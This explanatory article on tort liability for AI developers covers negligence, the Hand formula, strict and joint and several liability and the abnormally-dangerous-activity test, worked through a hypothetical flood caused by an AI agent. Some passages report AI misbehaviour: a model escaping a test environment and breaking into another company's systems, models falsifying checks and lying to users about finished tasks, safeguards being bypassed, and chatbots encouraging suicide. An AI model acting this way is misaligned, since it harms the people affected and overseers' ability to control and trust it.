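# Strict, joint and several liability for developers of advanced autonomous AI systems

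## Tort law and the AI supply chain: what the reader needs first

Strict, joint and several liability for AI developers is a proposed rule about who pays when an advanced AI system harms someone. A developer here means a firm that trains an AI model or substantially changes one. Strict liability means the developer would owe compensation no matter how careful it had been. Joint and several liability means that if several firms shared responsibility for the system, the injured person could collect the whole loss from any one of them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed the rule in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. Courts have long applied strict liability to blasting with dynamite, and joint and several liability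 to wrongdoers who together cause one injury, but applying them to AI developers would be new.

Suppose a water company puts its pumps under the control of an AI agent, a system that carries out many-step tasks on computers or other equipment with little supervision. The agent opens the wrong valves and floods a street, causing $10 million in damage to houses. Five parties were involved. One firm trained the model, another adapted it to industrial equipment, a cloud company ran it on its servers, the water company deployed it, and an engineer there typed the instruction that started it. The firm that trained the model had done all the testing that careful firms in its industry do. Who pays the householders?

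Under current American law, a careful developer probably would not have to compensate the householders. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Ketan Ramakrishnan, concludes that the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today is ordinary negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care. If the developer took reasonable care, the householders would have to seek compensation from the other four parties. If those parties were careful too, the householders may have to bear the loss themselves.

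### What the injured person must prove

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person, rather than the government, can sue. A victim who wins normally gets money from the defendant as compensation. In the United States, most tort law is state law, and judges made most of it one case at a time, so courts in two states could reach different results on the same facts.

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four things the plaintiff, the person suing, must ordinarily prove in a negligence case. The defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, as a driver owes reasonable care to everyone else on the road. The defendant breached that duty, for instance by looking at a phone while driving. The plaintiff suffered an injury of a kind that courts recognize, and the breach caused it.

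The last two need some care with AI. Courts readily recognize bodily injury and property damage, so the flooded householders qualify. They are warier of claims for lost money alone, such as a shop's missing sales while the street was closed, and much of the harm an AI agent can cause is of that kind. Causation has two parts. The plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them was close enough, a requirement called proximate cause. A defendant is typically liable only for injuries it could reasonably have anticipated.

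Strict liability removes only the need to prove breach. The householders would no longer have to find a careless act in the developer's training records, but they would still have to show that the model caused the flood.

### One accident under three standards

A gasoline fire in Washington State shows how much the standard of liability can matter. On November 22, 1967, a trailer tank of gasoline came loose from its truck on a freeway offramp, broke through a fence and landed upside down on the road below. Carol House, seventeen, was driving home from her after-school job when her car ran into the spilled gasoline, and she died in the flames (Justice Hale, 1972, *Siegler v. Kuhlman*). Nobody determined why the trailer came loose, according to LexPlug's summary of *Siegler v. Kuhlman*. Her estate sued the driver, the company that owned the truck and trailer, and the manufacturer.

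In negligence, the estate had to show that one of the defendants had been careless, such as by skipping an inspection or fastening a coupling badly. Because the failure was unexplained, the estate had little evidence of carelessness. According to StudyBuddy Pro's summary, the trial judge refused to instruct the jury on strict liability or on the doctrine that lets jurors infer carelessness from certain kinds of accident, and the jury found for the defendants.

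Product liability is a claim against the maker or seller. The plaintiff need not prove carelessness but must prove that the product was already defective when the defendant sold it. A coupling that left the factory with a cracked pin would qualify, but a sound one that the hauler wore out over years of use would not. An estate that cannot say why the trailer came loose may have trouble telling which happened. Although product liability is called "strict", claims about a product's design have worked more like negligence since 1998, when the American Law Institute restated the law of product liability to guide judges, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes.

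The estate won its appeal on strict liability. The Washington Supreme Court held that hauling gasoline in bulk on public highways is abnormally dangerous, and that whoever carries on such an activity pays for the harm it causes even after taking the utmost care, so it no longer mattered why the trailer came loose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) explains the difference between negligence and strict liability in terms of duties. A driver has a duty not to injure people by driving carelessly, while someone who blasts with dynamite has a duty not to injure people by blasting at all.

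On the court's wording, this liability reaches the party that carries on the activity, so it would not reach the trailer's manufacturer, which built equipment but hauled no gasoline. The wording is harder to apply to AI than to the gasoline case because it is not obvious whether the dangerous activity is training a model, releasing it or running it, and different firms may do each. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability for advanced AI, accepts in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 interview, that a court would have to decide this for each step. A firm whose own step was not abnormally dangerous would be liable only for negligence.

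### When a party owes, and how much

The proposal combines two rules that lawyers treat separately. "Strict" describes when a party is liable, and "joint and several" describes how much of the loss a plaintiff can collect from each liable party.

In the flood example, a court might find three of the five parties liable and assign 50 percent of the responsibility to the developer, 30 percent to the firm that adapted the model and 20 percent to the water company. Under several liability, the householders can collect $5 million from the developer, $3 million from the adapting firm and $2 million from the water company. If the adapting firm is a start-up with no money, they end up $3 million short. Under joint and several liability, they can collect all $10 million from the developer, though never more than $10 million in total. The developer may then sue the others for their shares, a claim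 called contribution, but if the start-up cannot pay, the developer bears that loss rather than the householders. States differ on which rule they use.

Any standard can go with any allocation:

| | Joint and several liability | Several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Each careless party owes the whole loss | Each careless party owes its own share |
| Strict liability | Each responsible party owes the whole loss, careful or not (the proposal) | Each responsible party owes its own share, careful or not |

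Strict liability and joint and several liability can each apply without the other. Two careless drivers who injure the same pedestrian may each owe the whole loss, although neither is strictly liable. Someone who alone causes damage by blasting is strictly liable but has no other defendant to share the damages with. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable under a product liability rule based on defects. Defendants in the same lawsuit can also be held to different standards, with the developer strictly liable and the water company liable because it was careless.

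Strict liability and joint and several liability should therefore be judged separately. An argument that developers should pay regardless of fault does not by itself justify making one developer pay another firm's share, and an objection to paying for other firms does not weaken the case for strict liability.

### How a frontier model is made, and who controls it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Ramakrishnan describes how one is built. The developer collects an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet and some of it now written by other models, and obtains computing power, generally from one of a few large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. The model is a vast array of numbers called weights, which start out more or less random. A training program repeatedly feeds in part of a sentence, compares the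 model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. The developer controls this stage, and a cloud company that only rents out machines has no control over what the model learns.

Initial training produces a model that can predict text and do little else. The developer then improves it by training it on examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that strengthens behavior that earns a high score. Training on problems with checkable answers accounts for most of the recent leap in coding and mathematics. Developers also connect the model to software that lets it search the web, run programs and operate a computer. By this point the model can work as an agent, and the developer is still in sole control.

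The next step is often internal use, though many people outside the industry assume it is a sale. Developers run their most powerful models inside their own firms, chiefly to speed up AI research and to test other models. The developer is then also the deployer, the party that puts the model to use, and there is no customer. Harm can begin at this stage, as it did in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. A rule that applies only to products sold would not cover such a case.

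When a developer gives outsiders access to a model, the method it chooses determines how much control it keeps. With hosted access, customers send requests to the model and receive its output but have no access to the weights. The developer can monitor for suspicious use, require proof of identity, correct faults as they appear and cut a customer off. It can also expand access in stages. In 2026, Anthropic gave selected parties, including organizations responsible for critical infrastructure, access to a powerful model before its wider release.

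In an open-weight release, by contrast, the developer publishes the model's weights, and anyone can download, copy and change them. This helps independent researchers a great deal, since they usually need the weights to study the inside of a model. But a person with modest technical skill can also train the safeguards away, and the developer cannot recall or repair the downloaded copies.

Other firms may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a particular task. That firm controls the extra training. If it fine-tunes the model through hosted access, the developer can monitor the training and withdraw the resulting model. If it fine-tunes downloaded weights, the developer may never learn that the new version exists. In the flood case, the type of access might determine whether the developer had any chance to stop the industrial version before it reached a pump.

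In the last stage, deployment, the deployer writes the agent's standing instructions, chooses its tools and decides what it can access. The water company, as deployer, connected the agent to live valves. The user sets the task and the agent chooses the steps, so nobody in the chain picks the particular action that does the damage. But the deployer could have narrowed the agent's permissions and, with hosted access, the developer could have shut it off. One firm can also fill several of these roles. Google, for example, makes AI chips, rents out computing power and trains its own frontier models.

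### Why developers cannot fully predict a model

Unlike traditional software, a trained model follows rules that no programmer wrote. The developer chooses the data, the general structure and the scoring, and training produces the weights, which people cannot read as they would read a program. Aguirre compares inspecting the weights to looking inside a brain hoping to see thoughts.

Developers therefore rely on testing, but no test can cover everything a frontier model can do for every kind of user. Small amounts of extra training, or better surrounding software, can also bring out abilities that did not appear before release, so people may discover the most effective ways of using a model, including harmful ones, only afterwards. Ramakrishnan cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though the best-protected ones took longer.

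Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because it strengthens whatever behavior scores well, whether or not the developer wanted it. In early 2026, AI companies told METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that they had seen models get around constraints, falsify checks and lie to users about finishing a task. METR inferred that training incentives caused this behavior.

The harm can still be foreseeable in the legal sense, because proximate cause generally depends on the kind of harm a defendant could anticipate, not on its details. A developer may be unable to predict which valve an agent will open, yet know that agents sometimes do things nobody asked for. But a negligence claim can fail even when the harm was foreseeable. A developer can run every test that its peers run and still release a model that floods a street, leaving the householders with no careless act to prove.

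### Who argues for the proposal and who against

Aguirre supports both strict liability and joint and several liability, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would impose both. Weil argues for strict liability in an essay, *Your AI Breaks It?*, but his case does not depend on joint and several liability. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, starts from joint and several liability and would make frontier firms collectively liable for catastrophic damage. The leading critic is Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School and defends negligence, with some changes, as the main basis of liability. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin also favor a negligence-based approach, while Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi would hold AI developers to a professional standard of care like that of doctors.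 The computer scientist Andrew Ng would go further in the developers' favor, confining liability to particular applications and excluding the underlying models. By Ramakrishnan's count, scholars who would wholly or largely replace negligence outnumber those who defend it, though most of the proposals to replace it predate today's general-purpose models.

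## Negligence, and why it is hard to prove against an AI developer

The householders in the flood example could sue the developer in negligence under existing law. Injury is easy to prove, since water ruined their houses, and a court would probably accept that a developer owes some care to people whose property its model may damage. Breach and causation are harder to prove. The householders must name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and this one did not, then show that the precaution would have prevented the flood. Shopkeepers on the same street who lost only sales may fail at the duty stage, before the court examines what the developer did.

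### The Hand formula

Lawyers often explain breach with a formula from a shipping case. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour, broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank. Her attendant had gone ashore the evening before. To decide whether leaving her unattended was careless, Judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), weighed three quantities: the probability P that a barge will break away, the loss L if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Skipping the precautions is careless when

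B < P × L

Economists now usually apply the formula to one precaution at a time, so that P is how much the precaution lowers the probability of the loss. Hand's own test was somewhat different, as Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, but the modern version is more useful for AI.

Suppose a developer could run a $10 million test before releasing a model, and the test would cut the chance of a $2 billion loss from 3 percent to 2 percent. The expected loss would fall from $60 million to $40 million, so the test is worth $20 million, twice its cost, and skipping it is careless. If the test would cut the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, it is worth $2 million, and a careful developer could skip it. The test breaks even if it cuts the chance by half a percentage point.

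After the test, a 2 percent chance of the loss remains. By the same arithmetic, if every further precaution would cost more than the expected loss it would prevent, the developer has taken reasonable care and is not liable for negligence. The victims then bear the $2 billion if the loss occurs.

### Proving one percentage point

To prove that the test would have reduced the risk by one percentage point, a plaintiff would need to estimate several other numbers. Suppose the untested model has a 3 percent chance of causing the loss, the test has an even chance of exposing the fault responsible, and the developer would fix an exposed fault two times in three. The test then reduces the risk by 3 × ½ × ⅔ = 1 percentage point. The developer's lawyers can dispute each of those numbers. A brake maker can draw on years of accident records for such estimates, but a new AI model has a short record or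 none, and the worst losses may never have happened before. An expert also cannot find the fault by reading the model's weights.

A plaintiff does not need exact figures, however. Hand had none in the case of the *Anna C*. He concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours because the wartime harbor was crowded, the January days were short and barges were constantly being moved. Ramakrishnan similarly argues that courts can judge AI developers without understanding how their models work inside. In car cases, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and the accident rates of the model line. When an employee causes harm, they look at how the employer hired and trained that person, and do not require an explanation of how the employee's brain works.

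That answers the general complaint that AI is a "black box". It helps less with rare, severe failures of a new model, because there is no accident rate for them. A plaintiff's expert might run the skipped test after the accident, if the developer still had the model and the court ordered access. The result could show whether the test exposes the fault, but not what the developer would have done about it.

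### When there is no settled practice

Juries often judge care by comparing the defendant with others in the same business. Hand also wrote the leading opinion on how much that comparison counts, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank a barge from each tow off New Jersey. The government broadcast weather reports twice a day, but neither tug had a working radio receiver. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could say it had done what nearly everyone did. Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He wrote that common practice is usually good evidence of reasonable care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts make the final decision. Where some firms had adopted a precaution and others had not, he was willing to say that those who had adopted it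 were right.

The case helps plaintiffs against a developer that falls behind its rivals. In the AXRP interview, Weil gives the example of a standard precaution that Anthropic and Google DeepMind take and Meta does not. The case also prevents developers from protecting themselves simply by agreeing on low standards. But the radio was cheap, reliable and on sale. Hand could name the missing precaution, and he had evidence that it worked, because four other tows had taken shelter after an earlier and milder forecast. A plaintiff suing an AI developer may be unable to identify a comparable precaution. In a 2024 letter to California lawmakers, which Weil quotes, Anthropic described AI safety as a field in which "best practices are the subject of original scientific research".

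Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argues that relying on existing tort law is premature while the norms of AI are still forming. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) agrees that the norms are unsettled, but he sees this as a reason to hold developers liable whether or not they followed best practice, since current best practice may not be good enough. He writes that a developer that does all the usual testing before release is unlikely to be liable for negligence, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail.

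### Can it be careless to release a model at all?

Weil thinks negligence law seldom examines whether a developer should have released a model at all. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether someone traveling alone needed such a heavy vehicle. By analogy, a court would ask how a developer tested its model, but not whether the developer should have built it. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's longer article on the subject, says flatly that under current law, declining to build or deploy a system does not count as a reasonable precaution.

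Ramakrishnan disagrees, with some legal authority. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty of care by marketing a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, Lord Reid remarked that nobody should play on a ground where playing creates a substantial risk to others. Under California's standard jury instruction, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would do, and the instruction does not separate the choice of activity from how it is done. Ramakrishnan argues that courts tolerate unnecessary driving because society does, and that society has no similar tolerance for releasing an AI system that might do serious harm in ways its maker cannot predict.

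Ramakrishnan seems to have the stronger doctrinal argument that a court *may* treat a release as careless, but a plaintiff will find it hard to win on that theory. When the precaution is to withhold the model, B includes the lost benefits of everything the model would have been used for. Suppose a six-month delay would remove the 3 percent chance of the $2 billion loss, but would cost the developer and its customers $500 million. The delay would prevent only $60 million of expected loss, so releasing the model was reasonable under Hand's formula. Unlike a drug too harmful for anyone to use, a capable general-purpose model has many benefits to set against its risks, so the argument that its developer should have withheld it will tend to fail even where a court is willing to hear it. Someone who cares only about total costs and benefits may think that is the right result, but the householders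 would recover nothing in negligence for their ruined houses.

### Evidence and experts

The developer has most of the evidence a plaintiff needs, such as test results, internal warnings and records of who approved the release. American plaintiffs can demand these documents before trial, but this is slow and expensive, and the expense lowers what they can expect from a settlement. The prospect of a lawsuit can also discourage a developer from looking for risks and recording them.

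The suit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him to, illustrates a dispute over breach. His family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google release. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model passed. To choose between those accounts, a jury would need to know what the tests could detect and what another few months of testing might have found.

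Someone has to explain the technical evidence to the jury, and independent experts are scarce. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the organizations that test frontier models, and still largely staff them. Some probably hold shares in their old employers, and the organizations depend on those employers for access to the models. Academics also have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. A plaintiff may obtain every relevant document and still find nobody able and willing to interpret the documents in court.

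### Foreseeability and causation

Arguing that the harm was unforeseeable may not be a strong defense for a developer, even if nobody expected what its model did. Only the general kind of harm must be foreseeable, so much depends on how broadly a judge describes it. "An AI agent damaged property while doing a job" is plainly foreseeable, but "an agent adapted for pumps misread a maintenance request and opened the storm valves" may not be. In the AXRP interview, Weil says that there is no single precedent to change here and that results may vary from court to court. Ramakrishnan looked for AI developers that had defended a suit over misaligned behavior by calling the behavior impossible to predict or prevent. He found none; each developer had instead argued that it took reasonable precautions. He thinks a developer that admitted releasing a dangerous model it could not control would be inviting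 punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish).

Arguing that the harm was unpredictable helps the developer more when someone else changed or misused the model. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly fine-tunes a copy of a model's weights to diagnose rare diseases. He doubts that any court would hold the original developer liable for a wrong diagnosis unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. The developer could make the same argument against the householders, about the firm that adapted the model for industrial equipment.

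Causation is a more serious obstacle, because in negligence the householders must prove both that the model caused the flood and that the developer's *carelessness* did. In the case of the *Anna C*, an attendant aboard would not have stopped her breaking loose, but he would have noticed the leak and called two nearby tugs, whose pumps could have kept her afloat. Hand therefore let her owner recover in full for the collision but only two-thirds for the sinking. In the tug case, the proof of causation came from the captain of one tug, who testified that he would have sought shelter if he had heard the evening forecast. The householders need similar evidence that the skipped test would have revealed the model's tendency to open the wrong valves, and that the developer would then have fixed or withheld the model.

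Weil argues that the opacity of AI models will often make it impossible to prove that a developer's negligence caused the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that courts regularly relax this requirement when it would shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. When a seller fails to give a warning, many courts presume that the buyer would have heeded it. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may find that the act caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain did not turn back for a sailor last seen more than five hours earlier. The shipowner had to pay full damages, although nobody could show that a search would have saved the sailor.

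These cases would help a plaintiff who can prove that a developer skipped an important test, but would help much less if the evidence of breach is weak. Courts are usually lenient because the plaintiff has clearly shown that the defendant did wrong.

### Harm without injury or damage

A developer can be provably careless and still owe nothing. Defendants generally have no duty in negligence to protect strangers from purely economic loss, meaning lost money that does not follow from an injury or from damage to the plaintiff's own property. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly audited a company, and a lender that relied on their report lost its money. The lender could not recover in negligence because it had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants. After a flood, a householder who pays for a hotel while the house dries out can recover that cost, since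 it follows from the damage to the house, but a shopkeeper whose premises stayed dry probably cannot recover for lost sales.

In Ramakrishnan's main example of such a loss from AI, a user tells an agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent defrauds a stranger to do so. The developer may have been careless in testing the agent, but the victim lost only money. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a stock trader whose escaped parrot says clever things about the market. Someone who loses money by following the parrot's advice has no claim against the trader, and he uses the comparison to show how little the existing rule distinguishes the two situations.

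Other losses can also go uncompensated. A chatbot may subject a child to sexualized conversation, but negligence law compensates emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, such as when a person narrowly escapes physical injury. An agent guarding a shop may lock in an innocent customer, but false imprisonment generally requires intent. An agent may repeatedly enter a company's database without damaging anything, but leave the company with a large bill for investigating what happened. Ramakrishnan calls these cases "remedial black holes". Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities may not cover them either, since it concerns activities that threaten physical harm.

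### The case for keeping negligence

Ramakrishnan accepts most of these difficulties and still thinks negligence should be the main rule. One reason is that the duty to take reasonable care applies to a model that escapes during internal use, to weights stolen because the developer guarded them badly, to an open-weight release, and to a dangerous but working model that a developer gives to the wrong customer. Rules written for products or for particular hazards would miss some of these cases.

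His other main reason is that general-purpose models produce large benefits that their developers cannot charge for. Consider a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it has reason to make the model refuse far more often than is good for its users. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the answer was unjustified. The same applies to a chatbot that gives a doctor a plausible but wrong diagnosis. If even the threat of a negligence suit would suppress something useful, judges can dismiss weak claims early by ruling that there was no duty or no breach.

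Weil answers that if a model's benefits exceed its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to pay for the harm, through higher prices if necessary. That works if the people who benefit are the people who pay. Ramakrishnan argues that the benefits often go to people who don't pay, so a developer facing the full cost of the harm and only part of the gain would hold back too much. How much of the benefit the developer doesn't capture is an empirical question, and neither writer estimates it.

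Negligence suits can also inform the public. A plaintiff who must prove carelessness has a reason to seek internal records, and the embarrassment of having them disclosed may deter a company more than the damages do. Ramakrishnan gives this argument limited weight because he finds it hard to justify making people with good claims spend more on litigation so that everyone else can learn something.

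### Letting the malfunction speak for itself

Negligence law can help plaintiffs who cannot say what the defendant did wrong. In an 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not show who had let it fall or how, but the court allowed a jury to infer carelessness, because barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. Lawyers call this doctrine *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". The trial judge in *Siegler v. Kuhlman*, the gasoline fire case, refused to instruct the jury on it.

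One version of the doctrine requires that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. This requirement suits a warehouse better than an AI supply chain, where the adapting firm, the cloud company, the water company and its engineer all had some control over the agent. A more recent version drops the control requirement and requires an accident of a kind that ordinarily results from negligence by people in the defendant's position. This version fits AI better, but it is not obvious which AI failures ordinarily result from such negligence.

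Ramakrishnan proposes a behavioral malfunction doctrine, under which a plaintiff who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could go to the jury without expert testimony or any other evidence of carelessness. He suggests that a malfunction might be defined as conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, conduct that violates a clear safety expectation held by users or the public, or conduct that contradicts the developer's own specific intentions for the model. Courts could also begin without a definition, as they did with product defects. Encouraging a user to commit suicide or endorsing a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is plotting to kill him would count as a malfunction, while a reasonable but mistaken diagnosis would not.

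In the proposal's weaker form, the jury may infer carelessness from the malfunction but does not have to. In the stronger form, the jury must find for the plaintiff on breach unless the developer proves that it took reasonable care. Either form would greatly ease the problems of costly litigation and scarce experts, and the stronger form would also put the burden of explaining the testing on the developer, which has the records.

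In the flood case, opening the wrong valves and flooding a street would probably violate a clear safety expectation, so the householders would get a trial. But the developer did everything that careful firms do, so it would present its testing records and could win under either form of the rule. The rule helps plaintiffs who cannot prove carelessness, but plaintiffs whose developer was careful still bear the loss, and they are the ones strict liability is meant to help.

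Ramakrishnan reasons that an egregious malfunction suggests that the developer either missed a test that would have revealed a serious risk or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. This is persuasive for a chatbot that urges a child to commit suicide, but less so for behavior that developers have seen in their models and do not yet know how to eliminate, such as getting around constraints. If careful developers' models do these things too, the malfunction is weak evidence that a particular developer was careless. A jury that still found the developer negligent would be applying something close to strict liability, and Ramakrishnan concedes that his rule brings negligence somewhat closer to strict liability in practice.

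His optimism about proof rests partly on *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first major lawsuit over a foundation-model chatbot. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss the claims. The ruling shows that such a complaint can survive an early challenge, but not that the plaintiff could have proved breach. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

### A wider duty of care

The malfunction rule doesn't help the victim of the fraudulent agent, because the developer owes that victim no duty. For such cases, Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognize a duty to take care not to release agents whose behavior would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. He rejects a general duty to avoid causing economic loss or distress as far too broad. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025, some users compared their grief to losing a friend, and a general duty could have let them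 sue.

He defends the narrower duty on three grounds. Many developers have promised governments that they will guard against this kind of behavior. A developer also has a closer connection to its agent's fraud than someone who taught a future fraudster to write software, because it made the agent and shaped its dispositions. Finally, in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee responsible. A dissenting judge objected that the loss was purely economic, but the majority allowed the claim because the bank knew, or should have known, that this employee was at risk of committing fraud.

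The analogy is imperfect because a supervised employee, unlike an AI system, can be sued and punished, so courts would have to decide separately whether each wrong carries over to AI systems. Because the duty would still be a duty of care, the fraud victim would have to prove that the developer was careless, with or without help from the malfunction rule. The shopkeepers would probably still get nothing for their lost sales, since opening the wrong valve by mistake is neither a crime nor an intentional tort. Ramakrishnan also suggests a duty based on clear safety expectations, which might cover them, but it would revive the old worry about economic loss, that one careless act can cost an almost unlimited number of people money.

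### Europe's attempt to ease the burden of proof

In September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have kept the requirement of fault but made fault easier to prove. EU member states mostly set their own rules on fault-based liability.

It had two main parts. The first concerned evidence about "high-risk" AI systems, a category taken from the EU's AI Act that includes some systems used to manage water supplies. If a claimant had a plausible case and had made reasonable efforts to get the evidence, a court could have ordered the system's provider or user to disclose it. If the defendant refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care, though the defendant could have tried to rebut the presumption.

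The second part concerned causation. Once the claimant had established fault and shown that the AI system's output caused the damage, the court could have presumed that the fault caused the output, if this was reasonably likely. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought causation was excessively difficult to prove. The defendant could have rebutted this presumption too.

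The directive would have given the householders access to the testing records and supplied the causal link between a skipped test and the wrong valve. They would still have needed to find evidence of fault in those records, and a developer that had met its obligations would have owed them nothing. The disclosure order might also not have applied to the developer, if the court regarded the firm that adapted the model for pumps as the provider of the high-risk system.

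In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. People in the EU who want to prove that an AI developer was at fault still have to satisfy the national rules that the directive would have eased.

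## The legal test for an abnormally dangerous activity

Courts impose liability for harm caused by a small group of abnormally dangerous activities, even if the defendant was careful. Blasting is the standard example. The rule comes from a case about a flooded coal mine in the north of England.

### Rylands v Fletcher

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held mill owners in Lancashire liable after water from their reservoir flooded a neighbor's mine. The reservoir, built to supply their mill, lay over five old mine shafts loosely filled with soil and rubbish. The engineer and the contractor apparently noticed the shafts but did not take proper care. The owners had no part in the work and knew of no weakness. When the reservoir filled, the water broke through the shafts and ran along disused tunnels into the mine.

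The rule came from Justice Blackburn in the court below. Someone who brings something onto his land that will probably do damage if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Blackburn treated stored water like straying cattle, sewage and factory fumes. He reasoned that the owner chose to bring the thing there and knew what it could do, so the owner should pay for the damage. Blackburn allowed an excuse if the victim caused the escape, and perhaps if an overwhelming natural event did. Lord Cairns agreed but limited the rule to a "non-natural use" of land. If water had collected and drained into the mine naturally, the neighbor would have had no claim.

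"Non-natural" is an awkward test, since it is fairly ordinary for a mill to have a reservoir. American law kept the principle of liability without fault but came to base it on how dangerous the activity is.

### The Restatement tests

American judges usually take the test from a Restatement. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, writes these books to set out judge-made law as numbered rules with comments. A Restatement rule becomes law in a state only when the state's courts adopt it. Maine's highest court adopted sections 519 and 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1977, in *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting* (2009), which Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)* reprints. For more than fifty years the court had required victims of blasting to prove negligence, and it overruled those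 decisions. The court counted at least 41 states that then had some form of strict liability for blasting.

Under section 519, a person who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is liable for the resulting harm despite having taken the utmost care. Section 520 gives six factors for deciding which activities qualify:

1. how high the risk is of some harm to people, land or belongings
2. how likely it is that the harm will be great
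3. whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
4. how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage
5. whether the activity is unsuited to the place
6. how far the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community

Under the comments to section 520, the judge, not the jury, weighs all six factors to decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. There is no formula for combining the factors, and one alone is seldom enough.

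The sixth factor, the activity's value to the community, has drawn the most criticism. In *Koos v. Roth* (1982), also in Open Casebook, an Oregon grass-seed farmer burned his straw after the harvest, and the fire spread to his neighbors' land. Farming groups urged the court to consider how much the seed industry depended on field burning. Justice Linde refused, writing that people disagree about what an activity is worth and that a plaintiff seeking damages is not asking the court to stop it. He reasoned that the loss has already happened and is a cost of the activity whoever bears it, so a valuable industry can pay for its accidents like any other. Even William Prosser, the scholar who drafted the section, told the Institute he would happily drop the factor if he could. He kept it because some states had protected their coal mines, irrigation ditches or oil wells because of their local importance.

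The Restatement (Third) replaced the list of factors with two requirements, both of which an activity must meet. According to Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, section 20 requires that the activity create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that it not be one of common usage. Place and social value are no longer separate factors. "Everyone involved" includes potential victims, so an activity that endangers only people who carelessly ignore a warning would fail the first requirement.

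A risk can be highly significant because harm is likely or because it would be severe, as Linde explained in *Koos*. A slight chance of an accident is enough if it could kill people or destroy a great deal of property, and moderate damage may be enough if it is very likely. The farmer in that case had plowed a strip around the field and brought a crew with mobile water tanks, and nobody could show that he had been careless. But the local fire chief testified that about one field fire in eight escaped. The damage to the neighbors came to $8,017. If every escape did that much damage, each carefully managed fire would cost the neighbors about $1,000 on average. The Oregon court put that cost on the farmer, whereas negligence law would have left it with the neighbors.

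### Risks that care cannot remove

The outcome of most disputes depends on whether reasonable care is enough to control the risk. In *Dyer*, a contractor set off more than 100 blasts near a family's house, the closest about 100 feet away. The middle of the basement floor dropped by as much as three inches. Six blasts slightly exceeded a federal guideline for vibration, but the family's expert testified that even blasts within the guideline can damage a house built on loose fill. That testimony helped the family's strict liability claim but hurt their argument for *res ipsa loquitur*, the doctrine that lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident, because damage that careful blasting can cause is not evidence of carelessness. The family still had to prove that the blasting had moved the floor, rather than age or ordinary settling.

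The chief justice dissented from the new rule. She wrote that blasters and their insurers had relied on the old rule for half a century, and that the court had no evidence about what the change would cost Maine's economy. The majority thought the cost would be modest, since the state already required blasters to carry liability insurance.

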